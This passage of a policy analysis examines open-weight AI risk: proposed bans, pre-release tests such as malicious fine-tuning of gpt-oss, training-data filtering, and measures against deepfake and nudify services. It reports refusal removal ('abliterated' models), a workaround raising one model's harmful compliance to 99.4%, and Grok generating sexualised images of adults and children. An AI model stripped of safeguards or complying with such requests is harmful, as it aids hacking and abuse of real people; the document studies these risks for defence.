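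Technology companies have made the objection central to their campaign against early limits, including in Microsoft's open letter. The companies were responding to talk of restricting Chinese open-weight models as punishment for distillation. Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance was still lobbying for this access in December. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push governments, universities and start-ups abroad towards Chinese models.

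Timing determines how much a domestic rule can achieve. Suppose American developers would publish some dangerous ability in month d, and foreign developers in month f. A ban that covers only American developers delays its public release by

max(0, f − d)

months. If the Americans would have been first by two months, the ban gains two months. If the Chinese release comes first, it gains nothing. The formula assumes that the ban does not affect f, though foreign developers may learn from American releases and take longer without them.

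A domestic ban on open weights can achieve more when combined with measures that slow foreign developers. Suppose, hypothetically, that Chinese developers would publish in month 4 and Americans in month 5. A domestic ban alone would not delay the first release. Chip controls and defences against distillation that held back the Chinese release by three months would delay the first release by only one month on their own, because the American model would come out in month 5. Combined with the ban, they would delay it by three months. It can therefore be misleading to judge each measure separately and dismiss it as futile.

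Delaying open release helps defenders only if they get the capability before attackers do. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* argues that giving both sides the same model is not good enough, since attackers could do great damage before defenders finish patching. This supports delaying the open release of the strongest models and giving defenders hosted access in the meantime. It is a weak argument for delaying a model that only matches what is already public.

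Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees with the companies that banning open-weight models would be a terrible idea, but argues that the models should still face risk requirements. It reasons that an American developer can foresee some of the harm its own model will do, whatever Chinese developers publish. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* sets a much higher bar for stopping a release altogether, requiring extraordinary evidence and a serious danger that safeguards in products and rules on use could not prevent in time. It concedes that the strongest argument for a restriction is that nobody can undo publication.

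Others would respond by publishing more American models. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that safer open-weight models should become a national priority. The Manhattan Institute proposes an antitrust exemption that would let leading developers cooperate on security and against distillation. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. Businesses might well switch to these models, and their users would then get better default safeguards. Attackers would have no reason to switch, because they could keep using the most permissive model available.

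An agreement with China would answer the objection more completely, and one may be possible. Lawfare reported in the summer that Beijing was considering its own export restrictions, which could cover open weights. In July President Xi Jinping called both for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not decided how to balance the two. Chinese restrictions would not recall GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 either, and a developer in a third country could still publish. But they could delay the next jump in ability, because few developers outside China and the United States are close to making it.

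## Making open-weight models harder to misuse before release

Governments have little control over a model once its weights are public, so a developer that wants to limit misuse has to act before publication. Most developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, which works only until someone removes the refusals. Some have tried measures that do not depend on refusals. OpenAI estimated how dangerous malicious users could make its gpt-oss model. Moonshot and, separately, a group of academic and government researchers kept hazardous material out of the training data.

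### How well refusals last

*Tampering* means changing an open-weight model to remove its safeguards or add harmful abilities. In 2026 a team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, built a standard set of tampering tests called TamperBench and applied it to 21 popular open-weight language models. The team was able to modify all 21 so that they bypassed their own safety protections, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

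That count shows that no developer in the sample had solved the problem, but not how much work each model took or how well it performed afterwards. The amount of work matters less than it might seem, because once someone has done it, others can download the result.

In July 2026 a counter-terrorism organisation published a pilot test that included two *stripped models*, open-weight models redistributed with their refusals removed. The testers asked 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, for help with terrorist activity and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Each request got a single answer, with no follow-up or attempt to trick the model.

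| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers that refused completely | 57% |
| Answers that warned of the danger and then helped anyway | 15% |
| Answers that gave real help beyond an ordinary web search | About a third |
| Compliance when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Compliance when the user claimed to be a researcher | 42% |
| Compliance by the two stripped models | 89% and 100% |

The results for the models with refusals removed show how often they comply, not how well they perform the task. Removing refusals can make a model worse at other tasks, and a model that complies with every request may still give wrong answers. Two models are also a small sample. The figures for ordinary models probably understate the danger, since a real user can rephrase a refused request, and the pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list.

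Some open-weight models did well before anyone altered them. Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, ranked among the safest models in the pilot, alongside Anthropic's Claude. But that ranking applies only to the version its developer published.

The organisation wanted developers to try removing their own models' safeguards before release and to publish the results. It knew of no developer that had done this for a major open-weight release. OpenAI had already done something similar with gpt-oss that was in one respect more demanding.

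### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that someone would tamper with the model and tried to find out how much harm the altered version could do. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) call this method *malicious fine-tuning* in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models.

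For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them using *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens behaviour that earns a good score. The model could browse the web as it worked. For cybersecurity, they trained it to write and run code to solve *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which players break into a system set up for the purpose and find a hidden piece of text.

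Removing a model's refusals exposes only the abilities it already has. Malicious fine-tuning can also add new ones, so testing with it gives a better idea of what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

The tampered gpt-oss did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's most capable closed models at the time. In both fields, OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. Gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing it would cause little new harm.

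The comparisons with o3 and with other open-weight models support this conclusion in different ways. Scoring slightly below o3 shows that gpt-oss stayed under OpenAI's own danger threshold, but its release could still help someone whom o3's hosted safeguards had blocked, because a downloaded gpt-oss would have no comparable safeguards. The comparison with other open-weight models concerns marginal risk. If an attacker could already download a model that was almost as helpful, keeping gpt-oss private would have prevented little misuse while depriving researchers and businesses of a useful model.

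Existing open-weight models already performed well on at least one test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on this test, and that DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both open-weight, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

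OpenAI's worst-case tests also used only methods available in 2025. People who downloaded gpt-oss can keep it indefinitely and apply training techniques and search tools developed later. OpenAI also chose the tests itself, and it wanted to release the model. But its study did test tampered copies, and a developer learns almost nothing about those by checking only whether its published model refuses harmful requests.

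### Deep Ignorance: filtering biology from the training data

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the knowledge to answer them, so a little extra training can make it answer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning dangerous biology at all by filtering it out of the text used for *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents. The developers of the protein model ESM3 had earlier left viral proteins out of its training data for a similar reason.

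Running an AI model over each of hundreds of millions of documents would be slow and expensive, so O'Brien and colleagues began their full filter with a simple word search. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents related to hazardous biology. Any document with fewer than two of those terms stayed in the training data, which cleared about 92% of the collection. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, then separated hazardous documents from ordinary biology in the remainder. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used to train a model.

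The researchers tested a strong and a weak version of the filter. In the main phase of pretraining, both versions removed every document that the keyword search flagged, 8.4% of the total. They differed only in a short final phase on more specialised text. In that phase, the strong filter again removed every flagged document, 9.4% of the total, while the weak filter kept those the classifier judged harmless and removed 5.0% of the total.

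They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on this data, each on 550 billion *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Because the amount of training was the same, differences between the models came from the content of the data.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. One question concerns mutations seen when H5N1 spread through the air between mammals, the kind of detail that the US advisory board asked journals to withhold in 2011. The model trained on unfiltered data got about 50% right, compared with 25% for guessing. The filtered models did much worse on the hazardous topics, but the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

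They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of extra training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier defences had withstood. An attacker would have to find and prepare about 225 million words to match that, at a typical three-quarters of a word per token. But this is only about 0.05% of the amount of text used in each model's original training, so a well-resourced group could train on more. Casper and colleagues note that enough extra training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make doing so burdensome.

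The filter helped much less when the prompt supplied the missing information. A filtered model could read a document about hazardous biology and use it to answer questions, and a search tool can supply such documents automatically. O'Brien and colleagues had some success with a second defence, which trains the model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous material. But none of the defences they tested withstood attackers who combined extra training with supplied documents.

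Filtering therefore works best alongside limits on access to new biological data, such as those that Bloomfield and colleagues propose.

It is also unclear how well the method works on larger models. The models in the experiment were small, and the team did not train them to compete with the best models of their size. Casper and colleagues say larger models might need more thorough filtering because they learn more from each example. They also note that the filter removed many harmless documents. This could make a model less useful to a virologist without noticeably lowering its score on a general test.

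The evidence from gpt-oss is less encouraging. Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues found one form of data filtering ineffective there. Details of the filter may explain the difference, but filters are hard to compare because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed. OpenAI's biology training also included web browsing, and a model that can look things up depends less on what it learned in pretraining.

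### Kimi K3.1 Pro's exploit scores

Moonshot tried filtering against a different danger, hacking, on a much larger model. It introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot made the model by giving the existing Kimi K3 much more *post-training*, the later stages in which a developer improves a pretrained model's skills and behaviour.

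Moonshot found that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as this training increased. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the improvement to security material in the general training text and security exercises among the reinforcement-learning tasks. Moonshot removed both for the open release but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect on its own benchmark, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The company compared the released model with a version trained without the removals. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds scores for two other open-weight models:

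| Model | Tasks solved | Same score out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, cyber data included | 90.5% | 19 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |

Filtering out the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%. But without the filtering, the extra training would have raised K3's score by 57.2 points, and the released model still gained 47.7. The filtering therefore prevented only about a sixth of the increase.

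Even this effect is uncertain. All four scores match whole numbers of successes out of 21, so the benchmark may have had as few as 21 tasks. If so, the released model failed only two more tasks than the unfiltered version, which could easily be due to chance. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing a comparison that few developers provide, but a larger test is needed to show how much the filtering achieved.

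NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how outside testers examined K3 in July. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The 32.2% is close to Moonshot's own figure for K3, but the tests were different, so the agreement may be a coincidence. The score also doesn't show how filtering affected K3.1 Pro. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that K3.1 Pro complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4% once they used a simple workaround.

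The released model was still strong at programming. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents on realistic tasks, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. This skill benefits legitimate users, but it also helps explain why the model was still so good at writing exploits.

### Why filtering suits biology better than programming

Casper and colleagues find that filtering training data works best when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has worked less well against general tendencies, such as toxic language, and against very specialised topics within a science. They leave open whether it can limit offensive hacking, because the skills overlap so much with those used in defensive security.

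Much of the knowledge needed to misuse a virus comes from experiments. A model cannot work out which mutation has a particular effect from novels, recipes or legal documents, so removing virology papers from its training data leaves a gap in its knowledge. Filters may need to remove a fairly broad range of virology. If a model knows nearly all of the field, a few examples might be enough to teach it the rest, which could be why narrower filters have been less successful.

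Writing an exploit depends more on general skill. The attacker has to read unfamiliar code, predict how it will handle unexpected input, run it and learn from errors, as programmers do when they fix an ordinary bug. If a developer removed every example of this from the training data, the model could not program. In Moonshot's test, K3.1 Pro did far better than K3 even though security data had been removed from its extra training. Either the model learned much of what it needed from ordinary programming practice, or the filter missed a lot of relevant material.

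Hackers also tend to have the information they need in front of them. Moonshot's test supplied the source code and a hint, and an attacker who targets open-source software can also give the model the code. The Deep Ignorance models failed in a similar situation, when the prompt contained the relevant documents. Hackers can also practice more easily, because they can see almost at once whether an exploit works, while a biological experiment needs a laboratory and may take weeks.

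A more effective cyber filter would also make a model less useful to defenders, who use many of the same skills as attackers to find a flaw and judge how serious it is. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The trade-off is smaller in biology, because most users of a general-purpose model never need to know how a virus could become more dangerous.

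### When each release adds only a little

Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to advance the absolute frontier of cyber ability, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. OpenAI had also defended gpt-oss by comparing it with existing models. Tse and colleagues' warning that small increases can add up over successive releases applies to both arguments.

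A release's marginal risk depends on which model it is compared with. On Moonshot's benchmark, K3.1 Pro scored 4.7 points below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, so it did not raise the best open-weight score. But it scored 47.7 points above Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had published about three months earlier. Zhang notes that marginal risk is hard to interpret because people first have to agree on a baseline.

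Suppose that developers consider a release acceptable if it raises the best open-weight score by no more than m points. After n such releases, the score can have risen by as much as

n · m

points. If m is 5 and the best open-weight model starts at 33%, ten releases can take it to 83%. Every developer along the way can truthfully say that its own model added little. Harm may also increase in jumps. If attackers gain little until a model can complete a whole attack reliably, the release that crosses that point may look no different on a benchmark from those before it.

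Moonshot's comparison with closed models does not prevent this, because the level it considers acceptable rises whenever a closed developer releases something stronger. The rule delays when an ability reaches open-weight models but does not limit how dangerous that ability can be. A delay gives defenders time to make repairs, as it did when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, but three months is short if each repair takes about that long.

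Hosted safeguards can weaken in the same way. David Sacks argued after the Hugging Face breach that as open-weight models improve, a provider has less reason to annoy honest customers with refusals. If hosted providers relax their safeguards, the next open-weight developer can point out that hosted models already offer the same help.

Developers can reasonably reply that withholding a model does not remove the capabilities that other developers have already released. If Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro private, every copy of V4.1-Flash would still have worked. Honest users would have lost access to K3.1 Pro, while attackers would have lost only whatever it did better. This reply is mostly right for a release that is clearly weaker than what people can already download. But a model that scores about the same as an existing one may still be cheaper to run or better at a particular kind of attack.

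The reply is much weaker for a model that would otherwise outscore every existing open-weight model. By Moonshot's figures, K3.1 Pro would have beaten V4.1-Flash by 4.8 points without filtering, but fell 4.7 points short with it. If that difference is not due to chance, the modest filtering kept Moonshot from raising the highest open-weight score on this test.

It also fails when several developers decide at about the same time. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 55% and two developers each have an unreleased model that scores 85%. Each can argue that holding back is pointless because the other will publish. If both publish for that reason, the best open-weight score rises to 85%, although it would have stayed at 55% if both had waited.

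A limit that doesn't change when competitors publish would avoid the problem of small steps. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with its "High" level is closer to such a limit than its comparison with other open-weight models is. But a developer that keeps to the limit alone may have to stop publishing while its competitors continue, and attackers can then use the competitors' models. The limit would therefore have to bind most developers near the frontier, in China as well as the United States. Zhang reports that British and American government bodies recognise withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear procedure for deciding when to do it.

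## Model hosts, app stores and payment firms: Hugging Face, Civitai and "nudify" services

After a developer publishes a model's weights, most people who use the model still depend on other companies. One company stores the file, another may run the model on a website, and others bring in users through search results and advertisements or process their payments. *Downstream enforcement* is action by these companies, or by governments that put pressure on them, to limit misuse. So far it has done little about models adapted for hacking. It has had more effect on services that make fake sexual images of real people, although some of the material has moved to other sites.

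### From the model file to the victim

Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, map the technologies behind these images. They list 11 kinds, which create the images, distribute them, help people find them, supply infrastructure or handle the money. A typical case might begin when someone adapts a published image model to produce nudes and uploads the new version to a model host. A website owner runs it on rented servers and advertises on social media. A customer pays by card, uploads a classmate's photograph and posts the result in a group chat. Each company involved knows something different:

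| Party | What it can see | What it can refuse to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model host | The file, its description and the uploader's account | Store the file |
| Website or app that runs the model | Every photo, request and result | Make the image |
| Server, security and login providers | Which site they serve, and complaints about it | Keep serving the site |
| App store | The app and its description | List the app |
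| Search engine or advertising platform | Search terms, advertisements and where links lead | Show the link |
| Payment firm | The merchant and its sales | Process payments |
| Social platform | The posted image and reports about it | Carry the image |

Only the nudify website receives the photo before the harm is done, and it makes money by ignoring what the photo shows. Model hosts, app stores and payment firms must judge a model or service by its name, advertisements and any complaints, which is easy when an app promises to undress women but hard when a model has no description. If someone downloads a model, runs it at home and shows nobody the result, the model host is the only company with a chance to intervene.

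### Stripped models on Hugging Face

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models stripped of their safeguards and tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". Casper had earlier put the number at about 7,000 in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, and *Uncensored AI in the Wild* examined 8,608 collections of model files on the site. These totals depend on the search terms, so the lower July figure is not evidence of a decline.

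Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A stripped model does not clearly break this rule, because its maker may have removed the refusals without planning an attack. In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name described it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". A month later the same uploader still offered another stripped GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting some conditions, and an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1. A different uploader described a GLM-5.3 version as built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed that it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed only one of these models. The way the removed model was described cannot fully explain the decision, since uploaders also advertised some of the remaining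 models for attacks.

Models stripped of their refusals have legitimate uses. Security researchers need help with malicious code, and hosted safeguards blocked Hugging Face's staff when they investigated the July breach. Scientists who study refusals also need models without them. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request, and later work on removing refusals built on that finding. Arditi now feels "a bit torn" about the results. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops the refusal-removing tool Heretic, says that it merely "turns a model into an answering machine".

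Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes this from offering everyone ready-made versions without them. His point applies mainly to people who can run a model but can't alter it. This group probably includes few users of the largest models, because anyone with the hardware and skill to run GLM-5.3 privately can probably also use a tool like Heretic. It includes many more users of small models that fit on a home computer, but those models are less capable. Removing stripped models from Hugging Face would therefore prevent fewer serious hacks than one might expect from the number of files.

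Uploaders can also use other hosts. Ollama, a separate online model library, lists stripped versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, several with around 30,000 downloads each. A takedown still makes a model harder to find, and a host can reasonably refuse to distribute something advertised for crime even if it is available elsewhere. The case for removal is strongest for models whose makers promise ransomware, since legitimate security testers can use a general stripped model instead.

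Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has drawn more attention to how the site enforces its policy. A company of Nvidia's size has a lot to lose from a scandal, but it also sells the chips on which people run open-weight models, so it has commercial reasons for both strict and lax enforcement.

### Stable Diffusion and models of real people

Image models became freely available before capable hacking models. In 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which turns a written description into a picture. People could download it and train it on new pictures, while DALL-E 2, released the same year, ran only on OpenAI's servers.

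Most now do this training with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. Suppose part of a model is a 1,000-by-1,000 grid of weights, a million in all. LoRA trains a 1,000-by-8 grid and an 8-by-1,000 grid, and adds their product to the original. The two small grids hold 16,000 numbers, 1.6% as many as the original, so they are quick to train and easy to share as a file.

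*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examines how people used this technique to make *deepfakes*, realistic fake images of identifiable people. Many uploaders said they needed only about 20 photographs of the person, and according to one online guide, the process took 15 minutes on a good home computer. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models that opened in November 2022, the researchers found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. At least one of these models depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the 2,083 deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face that the researchers studied more closely, 96% depicted women.

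These figures do not show how many images people made, or how many were sexual. About 15% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy" and well under 1% "nude", but uploaders had a reason not to advertise sexual uses. Civitai banned sexual images of real people from its pages but not the models that could make them, so a model with innocent sample pictures complied with the rules. Hugging Face had a stricter written policy, which forbade content published without the consent of the people it showed, but it still hosted almost 200 of the deepfake models.

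Both sites prohibited sexual material involving children. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models intended to produce it, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model there designed for photorealistic images of minors. That suggests a host can keep out much of what it looks for. However, in *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight model hosts and identified 1,105 models whose descriptions advertised sexual content involving minors, a category not limited to realistic images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material, has observed that offenders prefer open models. According to Casper, this is because the models run offline, where there is little chance of detection.

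### Payment firms and Civitai

Civitai depended on card payments. It sold a virtual currency called Buzz, which users could spend on generating images or offer as a "bounty" to whoever made the best model of a chosen subject. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* found at least one bounty for a private individual with no significant online presence. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes a notice that Civitai put on some of these bounty pages. The notice allowed only non-sexual, non-commercial images and explained how the person depicted could ask for the bounty's removal, which was little use to someone who did not know about the bounty.

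Under pressure from payment firms, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual content in April 2025, stopped users from earning money with depictions of real people and made those depictions harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Its card processor still dropped it, and from 23 May users could no longer buy Buzz by card or start new memberships, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported.

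On 22 May Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people, including harmless ones. Its *Policy Update* (2025) called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. Many users moved to a similar site, Tensor.Art, but in July it also restricted sexual and celebrity models under pressure from payment firms, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

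Payment firms could influence Civitai because it was a business, but they had little power over the uploaders, who mostly weren't uploading for money. Hawkins and colleagues counted about $1,500 in tips for all the celebrity models together. Civitai also still had a way to get paid, since it began accepting cryptocurrency, according to Catenaa's *Civitai Adds Crypto After Card Ban on AI Content* (2025).

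Civitai's new rule also covered images that weren't abusive, applying to a respectful portrait of a politician as much as to a fake nude. When a government bans an image, its maker can usually challenge the ban in court, but a website that loses its card processor has much less recourse. Payment firms can act faster than legislators because their decisions are harder to challenge. They may also drop lawful customers just because checking them costs more than their business is worth.

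### Where the models went

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their models before it deleted them. Users organised on the chat service Discord to save as many as they could and reposted more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about a seventh of the number of celebrity models on Civitai at the end of 2024. People may have saved others elsewhere or on their own computers. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* noted that Hugging Face executives had themselves called for an end to non-consensual deepfake pornography.

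Wang and colleagues give the most direct before-and-after figures. By May 2026 they had found 23,947 models advertised for uses that at least one major host restricts, about three-quarters of them sexual. On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's first rule change, a large batch of models from Civitai appeared on an archive site that publishes no content policy. The number of new models advertised for restricted uses on Civitai hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

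The monthly figures are a poor test of the ban on real people, although they appear to show that the rules had no effect. Only 935 of the 23,947 models depicted real people. The ban came on 22 May, too late to affect most of that month's uploads. The researchers also searched for models long afterwards, so they could have missed models Civitai had already deleted.

The 34,439 celebrity models on Civitai in 2024 and the 935 that Wang and colleagues found on eight sites in 2026 are not directly comparable. The first study counted everything with a particular tag, while the second used a limited set of search terms and included only models that openly advertised a restricted use. Models of real people have probably become harder to find, but only a repeat of the first count could show by how much.

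A takedown by one host does little if others keep the file. Suppose that a model is on m sites and that each removes it with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that it disappears from all of them is

r^m.

If each of eight sites independently has a 90% chance of removing a model, the chance that all of them remove it is only 43%. If one site never removes anything, the chance is zero. The archive site comes close to this. Wang and colleagues report that 12% of the models they studied were still available after their original hosts had banned them.

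The archive site mostly links to files stored elsewhere, especially on Hugging Face, which does have rules. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the files there to 424 accounts. About 80% of the folders holding them had no description or an empty one, so a search for suspicious words would miss them. But closing a few hundred accounts is much easier than judging thousands of models one by one. Hosts could also share lists of banned files, though an uploader can alter a file slightly to avoid an exact match.

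Removing every adapted model would still leave the general ones. Wang and colleagues had an AI model rate the harmfulness of images on a scale from 1 to 5. Images from adapted models averaged 3.42 on the subjects those models advertised, compared with 3.07 for the general models they came from. Adapted models are most useful for reproducing a particular person's face, but that advantage is shrinking because newer tools can make a fake nude image of someone from a single photograph.

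### Nudify services

A *nudify* service does this for people with no technical skill. The user uploads a photo of a clothed person and receives a fake nude or a sexual video within minutes. Many of these services do not reveal which model they use, but at least two of the ten most popular sites send photos to a model labelled Qwen, the name of Alibaba's open-weight family (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). A service built on open weights still needs a website, visitors and usually a way to charge them.

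Mainstream companies supply much of the infrastructure behind nudify websites. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 such sites, which found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 and that Google's login system worked on 53. Indicator, the publication behind the audit, estimated that such services earned more than $36 million. Forty-seven state attorneys general asked Google, Microsoft and Yahoo in 2025 to stop leading people to the services through search results. They also asked card companies, PayPal, Apple Pay and Google Pay to cut off the sellers.

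App stores have acted mainly after bad publicity. In early 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could show women naked or in minimal clothing. Together the apps had more than 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. These totals overstate the demand for nudifying if people also used the apps for ordinary photo editing. Apple and Google removed dozens of the apps after press coverage. Journalists have documented thousands of advertisements for nudify services on Instagram.

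A company that supplies an essential service can do more than remove a listing. MrDeepFakes, the largest site for sharing fake pornography, with over 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off and it lost data. The site had grown partly because many members of a deepfake forum moved there after Reddit banned the forum in 2018. Some users presumably moved again when MrDeepFakes closed, and nobody has counted how many stopped.

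The best-known incident of this kind involved a hosted model. In late December 2025, users of the social network X asked xAI's Grok to undress people in photographs, and it produced thousands of sexualised images of adults and children. Grok posted them in replies on X, so the same service made and distributed the images. On 9 January xAI restricted the feature on X to paying subscribers, but free users could still reach it through Grok's website and app. Because xAI ran the model, it could have blocked these requests everywhere at once. In April NBC News reported that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its app store.

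Hugging Face can also do more to limit misuse when it runs a model than when it only stores one. ThreatCluster's *Hugging Face Hosts AI Models Enabling Non-Consensual Deepfakes* summarises a study by the research group AI Forensics, in which 83% of the requests examined were to undress someone and nearly 7% targeted minors. AI Forensics recommended filtering requests and scanning the results.

Officials have sued some nudify services in American courts, but their powers over technology companies vary by state. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and found that only five explicitly cover technology companies. Most punish the individuals who make or share images. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue providers or developers of image generators if they lack reasonable safeguards. In May 2026 Minnesota passed a law against running a website, app or other service that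 nudifies people. Ding and colleagues interpret this law as not covering the underlying models, which would mean that a developer whose weights end up in a nudify app is not liable under it.

### The Take It Down Act and the EU ban

The US Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, applies after someone has shared an image. Since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a report. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it. Platforms do not have to identify the model that made an image, so the rule works equally well for images from open-weight and hosted models. But the victim first has to find the image, and 48 hours is long enough for many people to copy it. The removal duty does not apply to nudify services that only create images, or to sites that host the models.

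The European Union's ban applies earlier. Since 2 December 2026, it has been illegal in the EU to sell, supply or use an AI system that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A general image generator can stay on the market if it has adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). National authorities and the EU's AI Office can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, and victims can go directly to court (European Commission, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*). On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps off their services.

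Mantzarlis tested the ban that morning and found that nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The sites had attracted more than 38 million visits in October, 6.3 million of them from the EU. To avoid using a real person's photograph, the testers uploaded a realistic AI-generated one. None of the ten sites they tried rejected it because of its content, and six produced a free nude. Many sites asked users to tick a box confirming that they had consent, which does not prove that they had it. The test could not show whether a site would have recognised and refused a photo of a real person who had not consented.

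The missing site fell under Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a ban, although authorities had months to prepare. Austria had not named the authority that would enforce it, according to the Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026). Fines may also do little to deter an anonymous owner outside the EU. App stores, payment firms and server companies have offices and money in Europe, which makes them easier for regulators to act against.

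Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want the EU to make such companies responsible for checking their customers. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and counted 50 as affected by deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the women. That count combines very different cases. Fake sexual images of eight members, all women, were online at the time. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudify tool beside the person's biography or portrait. In other cases, search engines still listed pages from sites that authorities had seized, so the researchers want search engines to delete those results automatically. They also want the EU ban to cover gateway pages and the misuse of open-weight models. Covering both would matter if enforcement drove users away from the large nudify sites.

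### Why these services are easier to disrupt than private attackers

Few of these measures come with good figures from before and after:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
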